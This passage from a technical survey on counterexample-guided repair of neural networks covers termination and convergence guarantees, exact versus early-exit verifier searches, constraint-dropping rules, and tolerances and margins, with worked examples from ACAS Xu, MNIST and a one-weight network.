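A loop that stops has passed an exact search, so its final network is safe however the solver found it. As Boetius and colleagues proved, it is also locally optimal if the last update was a local minimum subject to the constraints in S. Different updates mainly differ in what they guarantee for a run that never stops:

| Each update returns | If the loop stops | If the loop never stops |
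|---|---|---|
| A global minimum subject to S | The best repair | Every accumulation point is a best repair |
| A local minimum subject to S | A safe, locally optimal network | Every accumulation point is safe |
| Any weights that satisfy S | A safe network | Every accumulation point is safe |
| A local minimum of a penalised objective | A safe network | The weights may converge to an unsafe network |

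The results in the table assume an exact search, compact sets, and continuous v and J. An accumulation point of local minima need not be a local minimum, because the neighbourhoods in which those minima are best may shrink to zero size. With only local solutions, J(θₖ) is also no longer a lower bound on the objective value of the best repair, so an unfinished run does not provide such a bound.

A known safe network makes the third row achievable without a global solver. The safe network satisfies every constraint that the loop could add. If each update starts there, reduces J, and rejects any step that violates a constraint in S, it returns weights that satisfy S. In the example, θ = 0 is safe, and increasing θ from there until any further increase would violate a constraint gives 0.7333, 0.5556 and so on, the same weights as the global updates. In larger networks this approach may end in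 a poor local minimum, but the limit will be safe.

### Termination theorems that assume a successful update

The classical theorem and some newer termination theorems assume that the solver succeeds. Kresse and colleagues prove that their repair method for learned controllers always terminates, but their Theorem 2 explicitly assumes that the step that combines all the repair constraints returns a repair whenever one exists.

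This is a reasonable assumption for their controllers, which have finitely many cells and actions. A constraint solver represents each possible choice of action by a yes/no variable and, given enough time, either finds a combination that satisfies all the constraints or proves that there is none. Kresse and colleagues limit the search for the repair closest to the original controller to 60 seconds, then use the best repair found, even if it may not be the closest. Their guarantee that the method finds a repair if one exists still depends on this step not timing out.

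With continuous weights in several layers, the same assumption would mean solving an ∃ℝ problem in every round. Preciado's termination theorem for contraction metrics makes a similar assumption about its learner.

Retraining can succeed without such a guarantee. On a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues compared their method with a loop that retrained the same type of controller on failing states and examples of safe behaviour. Both methods started with the set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, and both produced verified controllers for all five random seeds. Retraining took 25 seconds on average, compared with 2 for their method, and changed the output on 96.9% of states, compared with 8.2%. Its changes were also about nine times as large on average.

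### Telling a failed solver from an impossible problem

When an update fails, either the solver has missed a solution or no allowed network weights satisfy the constraints. In both cases, the log may show penalty weights that keep doubling while the violation does not change. In the earlier comparison on database indexes, only exact quadratic programming showed which of SpecRepair's failures were infeasible cases.

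To show that the constraints are possible, it is enough to find any weights that satisfy them:

- Check whether a safe network within Θ is already known. If so, the constraints can never conflict, whatever counterexamples the loop has collected.
- Drop J and minimise V_S alone from several starting points. A single result at or below zero settles the question.
- Freeze all the layers except the last and solve the resulting linear program. A solution within Θ also solves the larger problem. If there is none, this says nothing about repairs that change earlier layers.

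Proving that no allowed weight satisfies every constraint in S requires a positive lower bound on V_S over all of Θ. In the example, suppose that θ must stay between 0.5 and 1.5 and that S contains 1, 0.7333 and 0.5556. Among the eleven weights 0.5, 0.6, ..., 1.5, V_S is smallest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.0944. Every allowed weight is within 0.05 of one of these eleven, and v changes by at most 1.5 times as much as θ, so V_S can fall by at most 0.075 between them. V_S is therefore at least 0.0194 everywhere in Θ, and no allowed weight satisfies all three constraints.

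The same check with eleven values for each of 20 weights would need 11²⁰ evaluations (about 7 × 10²⁰). Global solvers reduce this number by discarding large parts of Θ at once, but they may still run out of time. If they do, the tool should report "unknown" rather than "no repair exists". If a solver proves that the constraints conflict, it helps to find a small subset that conflicts even without the others. Kresse and colleagues use such conflicts to decide where their method should try to intervene at an earlier time step. In network repair, the subset can help the user decide which part of the specification to check, or whether to enlarge Θ or unfreeze another layer.

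## How accurate the counterexample search must be

The classical theorem also assumes an exact counterexample search, which always returns an input with the worst violation. Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, since one is enough to prove that a network is unsafe. Attacks, which look for counterexamples by methods such as gradient ascent, are often faster than verifiers but cannot show that no counterexample exists.

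Between these lies the δ-accurate search, which may miss up to a fraction δ of the worst violation. The last column of the table assumes that the loop meets the theorem's other hypotheses:

| Search | What it returns | If it finds no counterexample | If the loop never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | An input with the worst violation | The network is safe | Every accumulation point is a best repair |
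| δ-accurate | An input with at least 1 − δ times the worst violation | The network is safe | Every accumulation point is a best repair |
| Early-exit | Any counterexample | The network is safe | The weights may converge to an unsafe network |
| Attack | Any counterexample it happens to find | The network may still be unsafe | The weights may converge to an unsafe network |

Oustry and Cerulli allow any δ that is at least 0 and less than 1. If the worst violation is 0.4 and δ is 0.25, the search must return an input with a violation of at least 0.3. If the worst violation is positive, the search always returns a positive one. A result of zero or less therefore proves that the network is safe, so the loop's stopping test still works.

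### Getting accurate answers from a verifier

A search that maximises v can track a lower bound L, the largest violation at any input tested so far, and an upper bound U, which v provably never exceeds on the region. The worst violation lies between them. If L equals U, the input that gave L is a worst input. If L is at least (1 − δ)U, that input is δ-accurate, because the worst violation is at most U.

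Mixed-integer solvers keep track of both numbers. They can also handle small weight updates, but in the search the weights are fixed and the input is unknown. Boetius and colleagues ran two kinds of search with ERAN, a verifier that uses such a solver. For early exit, they set the solver to stop at the first input that violates the property by more than a small threshold. In the exact search, the solver ran until it had proved that no input violated the property more than the one it had found.

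Branch-and-bound verifiers split the input region into boxes and compute an upper bound on each by replacing every ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input z can be negative or positive, the line αz is a lower bound on ReLU(z) for any slope α between 0 and 1.

At the third update of the one-weight network, θ = 0.5556 and the worst violation is 0.1778. The output subtracts ReLU(x − θ) and ReLU(θ − x), so an upper bound on v needs a line below each of them. A common rule chooses slope 1 if the neuron's input z can go further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. On the whole region this gives U = 0.6222, far above the true maximum of 0.1778. Splitting the region at x = 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.1222 on the left half and 0.2333 on the right. The worst violation is therefore at most 0.2333, so the input x = 0.5, with a violation of 0.1222, provably reaches at least 52% of it.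 The true figure is 69%. Choosing better slopes also lowers the bound, and slope 0 for both neurons gives U = 0.1778 exactly, without any splitting.

An early-exit search would have stopped at x = 0.5, but an exact search continues, discarding each box whose upper bound is no higher than the best violation found so far. On a safe network, an exact search doesn't have to do more work than an early-exit one, since both only have to bring the upper bound down to zero on every box. The exact search does its extra work in the rounds that find a counterexample.

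### Which current verifiers can do this

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent and bounds many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe separate modes for verification and optimisation. The verification mode runs an attack first, then computes bounds on the whole region, then splits it. It stops as soon as it finds a violation, so it is an early-exit search. The optimisation mode returns the best input it has found, and certified bounds show how far that input may be from the optimum. Bound computation stops after 360 seconds by default, so a repair tool should check the remaining gap instead of assuming that the answer is exact.

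NNV, which came fifth, has an exact mode that can construct the complete set of counterexamples, from which a user could pick the worst. The runner-up, vibecheck, includes a mixed-integer solver. Its developers built vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so adding an exact mode to an existing verifier may no longer be a large project.

The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP gives developers little reason to add a search for the worst violation, because a tiny violation earns as many points as the worst one. Its rankings therefore do not show which tool finds the worst violation fastest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and Ladner and colleagues report eleven teams and 3,618 problems a year later.

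A yes/no verifier can also measure the worst violation by bisection, with the user repeatedly asking whether any violation exceeds t and adjusting t after each answer. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* that these queries repeat much of the same work. They instead built the optimisation into the verifier Marabou, and this method was faster than bisection. It was faster than MIPVerify, a mixed-integer tool, on some problems and slower on others.

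Repair needs only an approximate worst violation. If the verifier returns a counterexample with violation s, the user can ask whether any input has a violation above 2s. If the answer is no, the counterexample is accurate to δ = 1/2. If it is yes, the verifier supplies a new counterexample with more than twice the violation, and the user repeats the question with the new value of s. If the first violation is 0.01 and the worst is 0.4, the answer can be yes at most five times.

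If a property uses "or", computing v involves a minimum. In Boetius and colleagues' experiments, a network meets the ACAS Xu property if at least one other advisory scores as high as "clear of conflict", so v is the smallest of several differences. Extra layers can compute this minimum, so the search has a single output to maximise. α,β-CROWN also supports minimum and maximum operations directly.

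### Convergence with a δ-accurate search

Let xₖ be the input that a δ-accurate search finds at weights θₖ, and suppose that the loop never stops. The classical proof extends in two steps:

1. All later weights satisfy the constraint at xₖ, so compactness and uniform continuity force v(θₖ, xₖ) towards zero, as before.
2. By δ-accuracy, V(θₖ) ≤ v(θₖ, xₖ)/(1 − δ), so V(θₖ) also tends to zero.

The rest of the proof stays the same, and neither step uses convexity. Even δ = 0.99 preserves convergence, although it may slow the loop down. (In the convex case, the bound on the cost gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − δ)², which is 10,000 here.)

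Repair may not converge to a safe network if the counterexample search has a fixed absolute error. If the violation the search finds, v(θₖ, xₖ), can be up to η smaller than the worst violation, V(θₖ), then V(θₖ) ≤ v(θₖ, xₖ) + η. Even when the violations it finds shrink to zero, the worst violation may still be as large as η.

This can happen, for example, when v = x − θ for inputs x in [0, 1], J = |θ|, and η = 0.1. The loop starts at θ = 0, and the search returns x = 0.9. The next update gives θ = 0.9, where the search may return x = 0.9 again, now with a violation of zero. The loop then stops, although x = 1 still has a violation of 0.1.

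Checking v on a finite grid has an absolute error of this kind. Like Preciado, Lv and colleagues compensate by requiring slack at every grid point, which avoids repeated counterexample searches. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a grid suits a system with a few state variables but not an image classifier.

Another remedy is to reduce η during the run. Oustry and Cerulli cite earlier algorithms that tighten an absolute tolerance whenever necessary. If the search finds no violation but U is still positive, the tool keeps the same weights and searches again with a smaller η. The inequality above again implies that the worst violation tends to zero as η does.

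Relative accuracy becomes harder to achieve near the end of a run. With a worst violation of 0.001 and δ = 1/2, the search needs an upper bound of at most 0.002. At a best repair, the worst violation is often exactly zero, so the upper bound must also be exactly zero. Rounding errors set a further limit because they do not shrink with the violation.

### How an early-exit search can fail

Proposition 4.5 of Boetius and colleagues shows that the loop may never stop if the search can return any counterexample. It uses the same problem, with J = |θ|, v = x − θ and x in [0, 1]. The network must output θ − x ≥ 0 for every input, so the best repair is θ = 1. The first update has no constraints, so it returns θ = 0.

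An exact search returns x = 1. The next update gives θ = 1, and the loop stops after a single counterexample.

Suppose instead that an early-exit search returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, where the N-th counterexample is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Each is slightly larger than the current weight θ, so it is a valid counterexample, but its constraint raises θ only to that value. The weights therefore approach 1/2, and the worst violation, always at x = 1, falls towards 1/2 but never below it.

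A search that always returns half the worst violation gives θ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The worst violation halves each time:

| Counterexamples so far | Exact search | Half the worst violation | Early-exit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, loop stops | 0.5 | 0.8333 |
| 2 | – | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | – | 0.125 | 0.7 |
| 7 | – | 0.0078 | 0.6111 |
| Limit | – | 0 | 0.5 |

After seven counterexamples, the half-accurate search brings the worst violation below 0.01, but it never finishes because θ is always slightly below 1. A δ-accurate search therefore preserves convergence, but the loop may never terminate exactly, even for a function that is linear in both the weight and the input. With exact search, the loop always terminates for such functions.

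The early-exit run is consistent with the two-step proof. Its first three counterexamples have 17%, 10% and 7% of the worst violation. This share falls to zero as the run continues, so no fixed δ below 1 covers the whole run.

In this example, the repair tool could easily prevent the failure by improving each counterexample before adding it to S. Gradient ascent from any input in [0, 1] leads to x = 1. In a ReLU network, the ascent may stop at a lower peak, so it is not guaranteed to find the largest violation, but it can only increase the violation of the original counterexample.

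### Exact and early-exit search in experiments

Boetius and colleagues (2023) then tested whether the choice of search matters in practice. They used four sets of repair cases:

- 50 cases for an MNIST digit classifier, each requiring robustness around 25 images.
- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated the same safety property.
- 100 cases for a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles will collide, each requiring robustness around ten inputs.
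- 50 small networks that form the first stage of a database index.

ERAN was both the exact and the early-exit verifier, and SpecRepair's penalty training removed the counterexamples. Every search returned one counterexample at a time so that no tool could gain an advantage by returning several. The time limit was three hours for each MNIST or ACAS Xu case and one hour for each of the others.

On the MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, exact search needed fewer updates more often than early-exit search did, but early-exit search was faster in most cases because finding the worst input usually took more time than the fewer updates saved. On the two sets of smaller networks, the running times seldom differed by more than 30 seconds, and on the index networks both searches needed the same number of updates.

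The success rates also favoured early exit on the larger networks. The last two columns show repairs that began with an attack and switched to the early-exit verifier when the attack found nothing:

| Repair cases | Exact | Early-exit | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82.5% | 100% | – | 100% |
| MNIST | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database index | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
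| Collision detection | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

Exact search failed on some MNIST and ACAS Xu cases because it ran out of time. On the smaller networks, the differences between search methods arose when penalty training could not remove a particular set of counterexamples. The choice of search hardly affected the quality of the repaired networks. On MNIST, for example, median accuracy was 97.4% with exact search and 97.5% with early exit.

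Even with the early-exit verifier, none of the failed repairs showed the endless creeping of Proposition 4.5.

### What attacks add

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated gradient steps to increase v and moves back into the input region whenever a step leaves it. In these experiments, it started from ten random inputs. On MNIST, it was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and could find counterexamples with larger violations. Repair that began with BIM was fastest in 70% of the MNIST cases, the early-exit verifier alone in 26%, and exact search in none.

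On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, even though all 34 networks were unsafe. SpecAttack, which searches the region globally, found them and was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier. But it sometimes increased the number of updates or made the final verifier calls slower, so it saved less total time than its speed would suggest. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and on MNIST it was not significantly faster than the verifier and tended to find smaller violations.

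BIM's failure on ACAS Xu shows why a loop must not stop just because an attack has found nothing. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entry, reports a property as proved if sampling and optimisation find no violation and the output range they find satisfies the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may be wider. Li and colleagues use attacks more safely. α,β-CROWN begins with an attack and tries more on the smaller boxes as it splits the region, but it reports a property as verified only when its bounds prove it.

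### Why early exit often works

Proposition 4.5 depends on an unlucky sequence of counterexamples. If the verifier in that example picked an available counterexample uniformly at random, it would halve the worst violation on average, and the weights would converge to the best repair with probability 1. Real verifiers do not choose at random, but there is also no particular reason for them to return counterexamples whose violations are an ever smaller fraction of the worst one.

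An input with a smaller violation can produce a better update. In the one-weight network, the second update sets the weight θ to 0.7333. The worst violation is then at x = 0.7333, and updating on that input lowers the weight to 0.5556. The input x = 0.6 has half the violation but lowers the weight to 0.4667, closer to the best repair of 0.2. The input x = 0.47 barely violates the property, yet it lowers the weight to 0.38. This may partly explain why exact search reduced the number of updates in many but not all of the experiments.

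The experiments also differed from the theoretical loop because SpecRepair required each collected constraint to hold with a margin of 0.0001. In the example of Proposition 4.5, this margin would force even the worst early-exit search to finish within about 10,000 updates. SpecRepair's success therefore does not show that early exit works without a margin.

The measured times may also be out of date. The repaired networks were small, and ERAN was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Parallel branch and bound could make exact search faster relative to the weight updates, but the competition did not measure this.

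A repair tool can run a δ-accurate search only occasionally, for example in every tenth round, use the fastest attack or early-exit search in the other rounds, and still be guaranteed to converge. The two-step proof still applies to the δ-accurate rounds, because all later weights satisfy the constraints added in them. The worst violations in those rounds therefore tend to zero, and the loop gets below any positive tolerance after finitely many updates. If an attack finds nothing, the tool should run the δ-accurate search immediately.

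Without the schedule, an attack that keeps finding small violations could postpone the accurate search forever. In the example of Proposition 4.5, a half-accurate search in every tenth round would reduce the worst violation to below 0.01 within 70 rounds, even if all the other counterexamples were as unhelpful as possible.

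## Deciding which old counterexamples to keep

The Blankenship–Falk loop never removes an input from S, so each weight update has one more constraint than the last. An exchange method may also discard old constraints. Flinth, de Gournay and Weiss (2019), in *On the linear convergence rates of exchange and continuous methods*, trace these methods back to 1934. Their general rule allows the next set to contain any of the current inputs and any of the newly found ones. The name comes from adding some points while dropping others, but not all sources use it this way. The "exchange method" in the survey by López and Still only adds constraints, while *An Inexact Primal-Dual Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Programming* (2018) uses "cutting plane methods" for methods that never drop constraints.

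Removing old counterexamples was attractive because a solver that handles all the constraints together slows down as they accumulate. Topkis (1970), in *Cutting-plane methods without nested constraint sets*, gave conditions for dropping inactive constraints after each update. Flinth and colleagues add that the collected points tend to cluster, and that many nearly identical constraints make the solver's answers less accurate. In repair, the slowdown is worst for mixed-integer updates, where each counterexample can add a hundred or more binary variables.

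### Why removal is safe in convex problems

A constraint is inactive at the new weights θₖ if v(θₖ, x) is below zero, and active if it is exactly zero. Blankenship and Falk allowed inactive constraints to be removed in the special case where J, the set Θ and every constraint are convex.

In that case, dropping the inactive constraints does not lower the minimum of J. Suppose that some weights θ′ satisfied all the active constraints and had a lower J than θₖ. By convexity, a short step from θₖ towards θ′ would reduce J and keep the active constraints satisfied. By continuity, a short enough step would also keep the inactive constraints satisfied. This contradicts the fact that θₖ minimised J before any constraints were dropped.

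If J is also μ-strongly convex, convergence follows in three steps, assuming an exact search:

1. θₖ minimises J subject to the constraints that remain, and θₖ₊₁ satisfies them too. Strong convexity then gives J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ) + (μ/2)‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².
2. J(θₖ) can never exceed the value at the best repair, so the steps ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖ must shrink to zero.
3. θₖ violates the constraint at its worst input xₖ by V(θₖ), and θₖ₊₁ satisfies it. Since the two weights get ever closer, V(θₖ) tends to zero.

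The classical proof compares θₖ with weights from much later in the run, so it needs xₖ to stay in S forever. This proof only needs xₖ to stay for one update. Without strong convexity, the weights can keep moving between solutions with the same J, and the second step fails.

A loop may need to keep few old constraints. In the convex loop that converges to √2, only the newest constraint is active at each weight, so the loop produces the same weights (2, 1.5, 1.4167 and so on) even if it drops all the older ones.

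### Keeping positive multipliers or merging constraints

In 2010, Zhang, Wu and López proposed a stricter rule for convex problems, which keeps only active constraints with positive Lagrange multipliers. An active constraint can have a multiplier of zero. For example, if three constraint lines meet at a corner in the plane, two may be enough to hold the solution there, so the rule can drop the third. In general, the number of constraints needed is at most the number of weights and biases being repaired. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has 250 weights and five biases, so repairing it needs at most 255 constraints, regardless of the number of iterations.

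Oustry and Cerulli prove their convergence rate for a family of rules for deciding which constraints to keep. The loop may keep everything, keep only the constraints with positive multipliers, or drop a constraint once it has been inactive for a given number of updates. It may also replace all the old constraints with their average, weighted by the multipliers. Each update then has two constraints, this average and the newest constraint.

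Merging the old constraints into their average works because they are linear in the weights. Every safe network satisfies the average, and minimizing subject to the average alone still gives θₖ. The guaranteed progress in each round depends only on the average and the new constraint, so every rule has the same bound on the number of updates, though the actual number may differ.

The bound again requires J to be strongly convex, and merging can fail without it. Take the earlier problem of minimising −p + 1.5q subject to the tangents of a parabola. After the tangents at t = 0 and t = 1, the solution is (0.5, 0), with multipliers of 1 and 0.5. The merged constraint turns out to be

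−p + 1.5q ≥ −0.5,

which requires only that the objective not fall below its current value. All information about the shape of the parabola is gone. With ties resolved unfavourably, the loop then visits (−0.25, −0.5), (1, 0.3333) and (0.5, 0) in turn, forever. The objective stays at −0.5, while the true optimum is −1/6. A last-layer repair that minimises the sum of absolute changes or the largest single change is also a linear program, so it should not merge constraints in this way.

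Merging has another disadvantage in repair. A merged constraint is a list of coefficients computed from the frozen layers' features, and it no longer corresponds to any input. If the user later unfreezes an earlier layer, the features change and the merged constraint becomes meaningless, while the original counterexamples remain valid for any choice of weights.

### A cycle on the example network

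The network with one repairable bias shows what can happen without convexity. Suppose the loop drops every constraint that is inactive at the new weight, then adds the worst input. Both steps are still exact.

| Update | S | θ | J(θ) | Worst input | Worst violation | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | – |
| 2 | {1} | 0.7333 | 0.0711 | 0.7333 | 0.2667 | – |
| 3 | {1, 0.7333} | 0.5556 | 0.1975 | 0.5556 | 0.1778 | 1 |
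| 4 | {0.7333, 0.5556} | 1.2667 | 0.0711 | 1 | 0.2667 | 0.5556 |
| 5 | {0.7333, 1} | 0.5556 | 0.1975 | 0.5556 | 0.1778 | 1 |
| 6 | {0.7333, 0.5556} | 1.2667 | 0.0711 | 1 | 0.2667 | 0.5556 |

The first three weights are the same as in the loop that keeps everything. At θ = 0.5556, the constraint at x = 1 has plenty of slack, since v is −0.2667 there, but it was the only constraint that ruled out the weights from 1.2667 to 1.5. The constraint at x = 0.7333 excludes only the weights between 0.5556 and 1.2667. The fourth update therefore moves the weight to 1.2667, which is closer than 0.5556 to the original weight of 1. The search then finds x = 1 again, which pushes the weight back to 0.5556, and the loop repeats these two updates forever. A loop that keeps every counterexample converges to the best repair, 0.2.

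In a convex problem, J could not have fallen from 0.1975 to 0.0711. The proof above relies on a short step from the current weight towards the better one, but here such a step immediately violates the constraint at x = 0.7333. Without convexity, a constraint with slack at the current weight can be the only one that excludes a distant region with lower J.

Waiting longer before dropping a constraint does not solve the problem. If the loop drops a constraint only after it has been inactive at two successive weights, J first falls at the fifth update instead of the fourth, and at the eighth the loop returns to θ = 1, the original unsafe network. Any fixed waiting period fails in this example because only inputs above 0.6 rule out θ = 1, and they are all inactive when θ is near 0.2. If the weights approached 0.2, the loop would eventually drop all those inputs and return to θ = 1.

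Fine-tuning on only the latest counterexample removes all the earlier ones. With exact updates on this network, the weights then alternate between 0.7333 and 1.2667. Both are the same distance from 1, so J stays at 0.0711 and the problem can't be detected from J.

### Removal without convexity

Bigi and Tomassini show that removal can be safe in some non-convex problems if the method also limits how far the weights move. Each round of their method works as follows:

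1. Minimise J plus a penalty on the largest violation in S, plus ‖θ − θₖ‖²/(2γ), which discourages large steps.
2. Search for the worst input. If its violation exceeds the largest one in S by more than a tolerance δₖ (counting negative values as zero), add the input and repeat step 1 without moving the centre θₖ.
3. Otherwise accept the new weights. Keep the initial inputs, the earlier ones that are active or violated, the worst input overall and the worst of those used in the last minimisation. The rest can go.

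The tolerances must have a finite sum, and γ must be small enough if J is unbounded below. As with the basic penalty method, the guarantee covers only stationary points and requires Clarke regularity, which the example network lacks. It also requires the penalty weight to stay bounded.

The repeated search in step 2 matters as much as the limit on step length. Suppose the only change to the cycling loop, from θ = 0.5556 on, is to add (θ − θₖ)² to its objective. The next update correctly moves left to 0.4370. But by then the loop has also dropped x = 0.7333, and the following update jumps to 0.9111. Bigi and Tomassini's search would test such a jump before accepting it, while still keeping all the inputs collected in that round.

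In tests on 100 convex problems with 50 variables, dropping constraints cut the mean time for the method described here from 17.1 to 12.1 seconds but raised the mean number of searches from 16.1 to 22.4. Each search was over a single number between 0 and 1. If every search had taken another 0.8 seconds, the extra searches would have cancelled the saving. Exact search on a neural network often takes far longer than that, so dropping constraints could easily make a repair slower overall.

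### Choosing a rule for repair

For gradient-based updates, keeping every old counterexample is the safe default. Each one takes about as much computation as a training point: one forward and one backward pass through the network. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so 500 counterexamples would add less than 1% to the computation for each pass over the data. Storing one takes about three kilobytes. Existing repair loops, including those of Goldberger and colleagues and of Boetius and Leue, mostly keep old counterexamples.

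If the solver cannot handle all the constraints, the tool can move the inactive ones to an archive instead of deleting them. After each update, it evaluates the network on the archived inputs, which needs only forward passes. If any input violates the property, the tool restores its constraint and solves again before calling the verifier. In the example, the fourth update first returns a weight of 1.2667. The archived input x = 1 violates the property at that weight, and restoring its constraint gives 0.4370, the same weight as in the loop that keeps everything. With a global solver, the result is always a minimiser under all the constraints, so the classical theorem still applies.

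Comparing J with its previous value takes less computation. With global updates, J can fall only because constraints were removed, so the tool should restore them and solve again. If J falls repeatedly, as it would in the example, the tool should stop removing constraints. With a local solver, a fall in J is weaker evidence that removal was the cause, since training may also have found a better minimum.

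The check on J misses cycles between tied solutions, such as the one between 0.7333 and 1.2667. If the tool has no room even for an archive, it can allow removals only when J has risen by some fixed amount κ since the last removal. J is never negative for the usual objectives, and global updates keep it at or below J\*, its value at the best repair, so there can be at most J\*/κ removals. After the last removal, the loop keeps every counterexample and therefore converges. With κ = 0.1, there can be at most six removals for the example network.

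In a log, a cycle differs from slow convergence or runaway weights in that the worst violation moves among the same few values, here 0.1778 and 0.2667, while the distance from the original weights stays bounded. The clearest sign is that the verifier returns an input it has found before. If that input was still in S, the solver failed to fix it when updating the weights. If the tool had dropped it, the removal probably caused the cycle. Gradient training seldom reproduces exactly the same weights, so the tool should look for new counterexamples very close to old ones, which requires keeping at least a record of the inputs it has dropped.

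## Setting a tolerance or a margin so that the loop stops

On the one-weight network, the loop runs forever even if it keeps every counterexample and solves both steps exactly. The user can make it stop by accepting any network whose worst violation is at most a tolerance ε, or by requiring every weight update to satisfy the collected constraints with a margin m. A tolerance may leave a slight violation in the final network, while a margin leaves none but requires a strictly safe network (one with V below zero) to exist.

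### How many updates a tolerance allows

Suppose that the repair may change p weights and that the allowed set Θ lies inside a ball of radius R. Suppose also that v changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, at every input. Each update must satisfy all the constraints in S, and the search must return an input with a violation above ε whenever one exists. The number of updates then has a limit:

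1. The weights θₖ violate the constraint at xₖ by more than ε, and all later weights satisfy it. Moving from θₖ to any later θⱼ therefore lowers v at xₖ by more than ε, so the two are more than ε/L apart.
2. Draw a ball of radius ε/(2L) around each of the weights. No two of these balls overlap, because their centres are more than ε/L apart.
3. All the balls fit inside one ball of radius R + ε/(2L).
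4. In p dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius to the power p. The number of balls is therefore at most the ratio of the two radii to the power p, which is (1 + 2RL/ε)ᵖ.

The loop stops after at most that many updates, including the last one. The argument does not use convexity or require the updates to minimise J. The search need not be exact either, since an early-exit verifier is enough if the user gives it the loosened property v ≤ ε.

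Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) published this argument for robust optimisation in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* and noted that it does not need convexity. In the notation used here, their bound is (1 + RL/ε)ᵖ. It lacks the factor of 2 because they compute the volume of balls of diameter ε/L as if ε/L were the radius.

A small example shows that the factor matters. Let v = 0.1 − |θ − x| and J = θ, with θ in [0, 1] and x in [0, 0.9], so that L = 1 and R = 0.5. The worst input for an unsafe θ is x = θ, and its constraint rules out only the weights less than 0.1 away. The loop therefore makes eleven updates, visiting 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which is safe. For ε = 0.09, the published formula gives a limit of six updates, and the corrected one gives a limit of twelve.

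### From one weight to 13,305

In the network with one repairable bias, θ lies in [−1, 1.5], so R = 1.25, and L = 1.5. For ε = 0.01 the bound is 376 updates, but the loop stops at the eleventh update, after ten counterexamples, with θ = 0.2139 and a worst violation of 0.0069.

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. Even if R, L and ε were the same as in the small example, the bound would be 376 to the power 13,305, which is more than 10^34,000. If only the 255 parameters of the last layer were repaired, the bound would still be more than 10^650. The formula proves that the run is finite but gives no useful estimate of how long it will take.

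Mutapcic and Boyd observe that the method needs far fewer iterations in practice than their bound. In one of their experiments, they chose signal weights for 40 antennas so that the array would reject signals from unwanted directions even if each antenna was slightly out of place. With 81 real variables, the bound would exceed 10³⁸ even if ε were as large as RL, but the method reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 iterations.

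Any bound that depends only on p, R, L and ε must grow exponentially with p. Let the weights θ and the inputs x range over the same p-dimensional ball of radius R, and let v = c − ‖θ − x‖. Every weight vector is unsafe, and each counterexample x rules out only the weight vectors less than c away from x. The loop therefore needs at least (R/c)ᵖ counterexamples before it can report that no repair exists. With p = 20 and c = R/10, it needs at least 10²⁰ counterexamples.

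A better guarantee has to use more information about v. Oustry and Cerulli's convergence rate does this for last-layer repair with a squared-distance objective. The number of updates needed is then proportional to 1/ε, and the number of weights does not appear as an exponent.

### Exact termination with a margin

With a margin, the weight update requires v(θ, x) ≤ −m at every input in S, while the search still looks for inputs where v is above zero. This is the same as running the tolerance loop on a stricter property. If v′ = v + m, the updates enforce v′ ≤ 0 and the search looks for v′ > m. The earlier bound therefore applies with ε = m, and the loop stops after at most

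(1 + 2RL/m)ᵖ updates.

With a margin, v′ ≤ m means v ≤ 0, so the final network is completely safe. The search can return a violation of any size, as long as it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A margin therefore also prevents the endless run of tiny violations that an early-exit search can otherwise produce.

On the one-weight network, a margin of 0.01 changes the update rule to θₖ₊₁ = 0.18 + (2/3)(θₖ − 0.18). The weights now head for 0.18 instead of 0.2 and become safe on the way. The loop stops at the eleventh update with θ = 0.1942, slightly further from the original weight of 1 than the best repair, 0.2. Other margins give these results:

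| Margin m | Updates | Final θ | J(θ) | Bound on updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.1556 | 0.7131 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1975 | 0.6440 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.1942 | 0.6493 | 376 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 0.1998 | 0.6403 | 3,751 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 0.19996 | 0.6401 | 37,501 |

Dividing the margin by ten makes the bound about ten times as large but adds only five or six updates here. A smaller margin does not always give a lower final objective value, because that value depends on how far the last update overshoots 0.2. With global updates, the final value never exceeds that of the best network that meets the margin at every input. For m = 0.01, that network has θ = 0.18 and an objective value of 0.6724.

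This table uses an exact search. A search that exits early could, in the worst case, return inputs that barely violate the property. Each step after the second update could then be as short as m/L, or about 0.0067 for m = 0.01, and the loop would need about 80 updates.

The open question of Boetius and colleagues about exact termination concerns the loop without a margin. With a margin, the loop terminates if the weights are bounded, the tool keeps every counterexample and each update succeeds. Every ReLU network has a finite L on bounded sets of weights and inputs. If v is merely continuous, there is still a distance d such that moving the weights by less than d changes v by less than m at every input, and the bound becomes (1 + 2R/d)ᵖ.

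### When no margin is possible

If some network in Θ has a worst violation of −m or less, it satisfies all the tightened constraints, so they can never conflict. Otherwise an update may have no solution even when a safe network exists.

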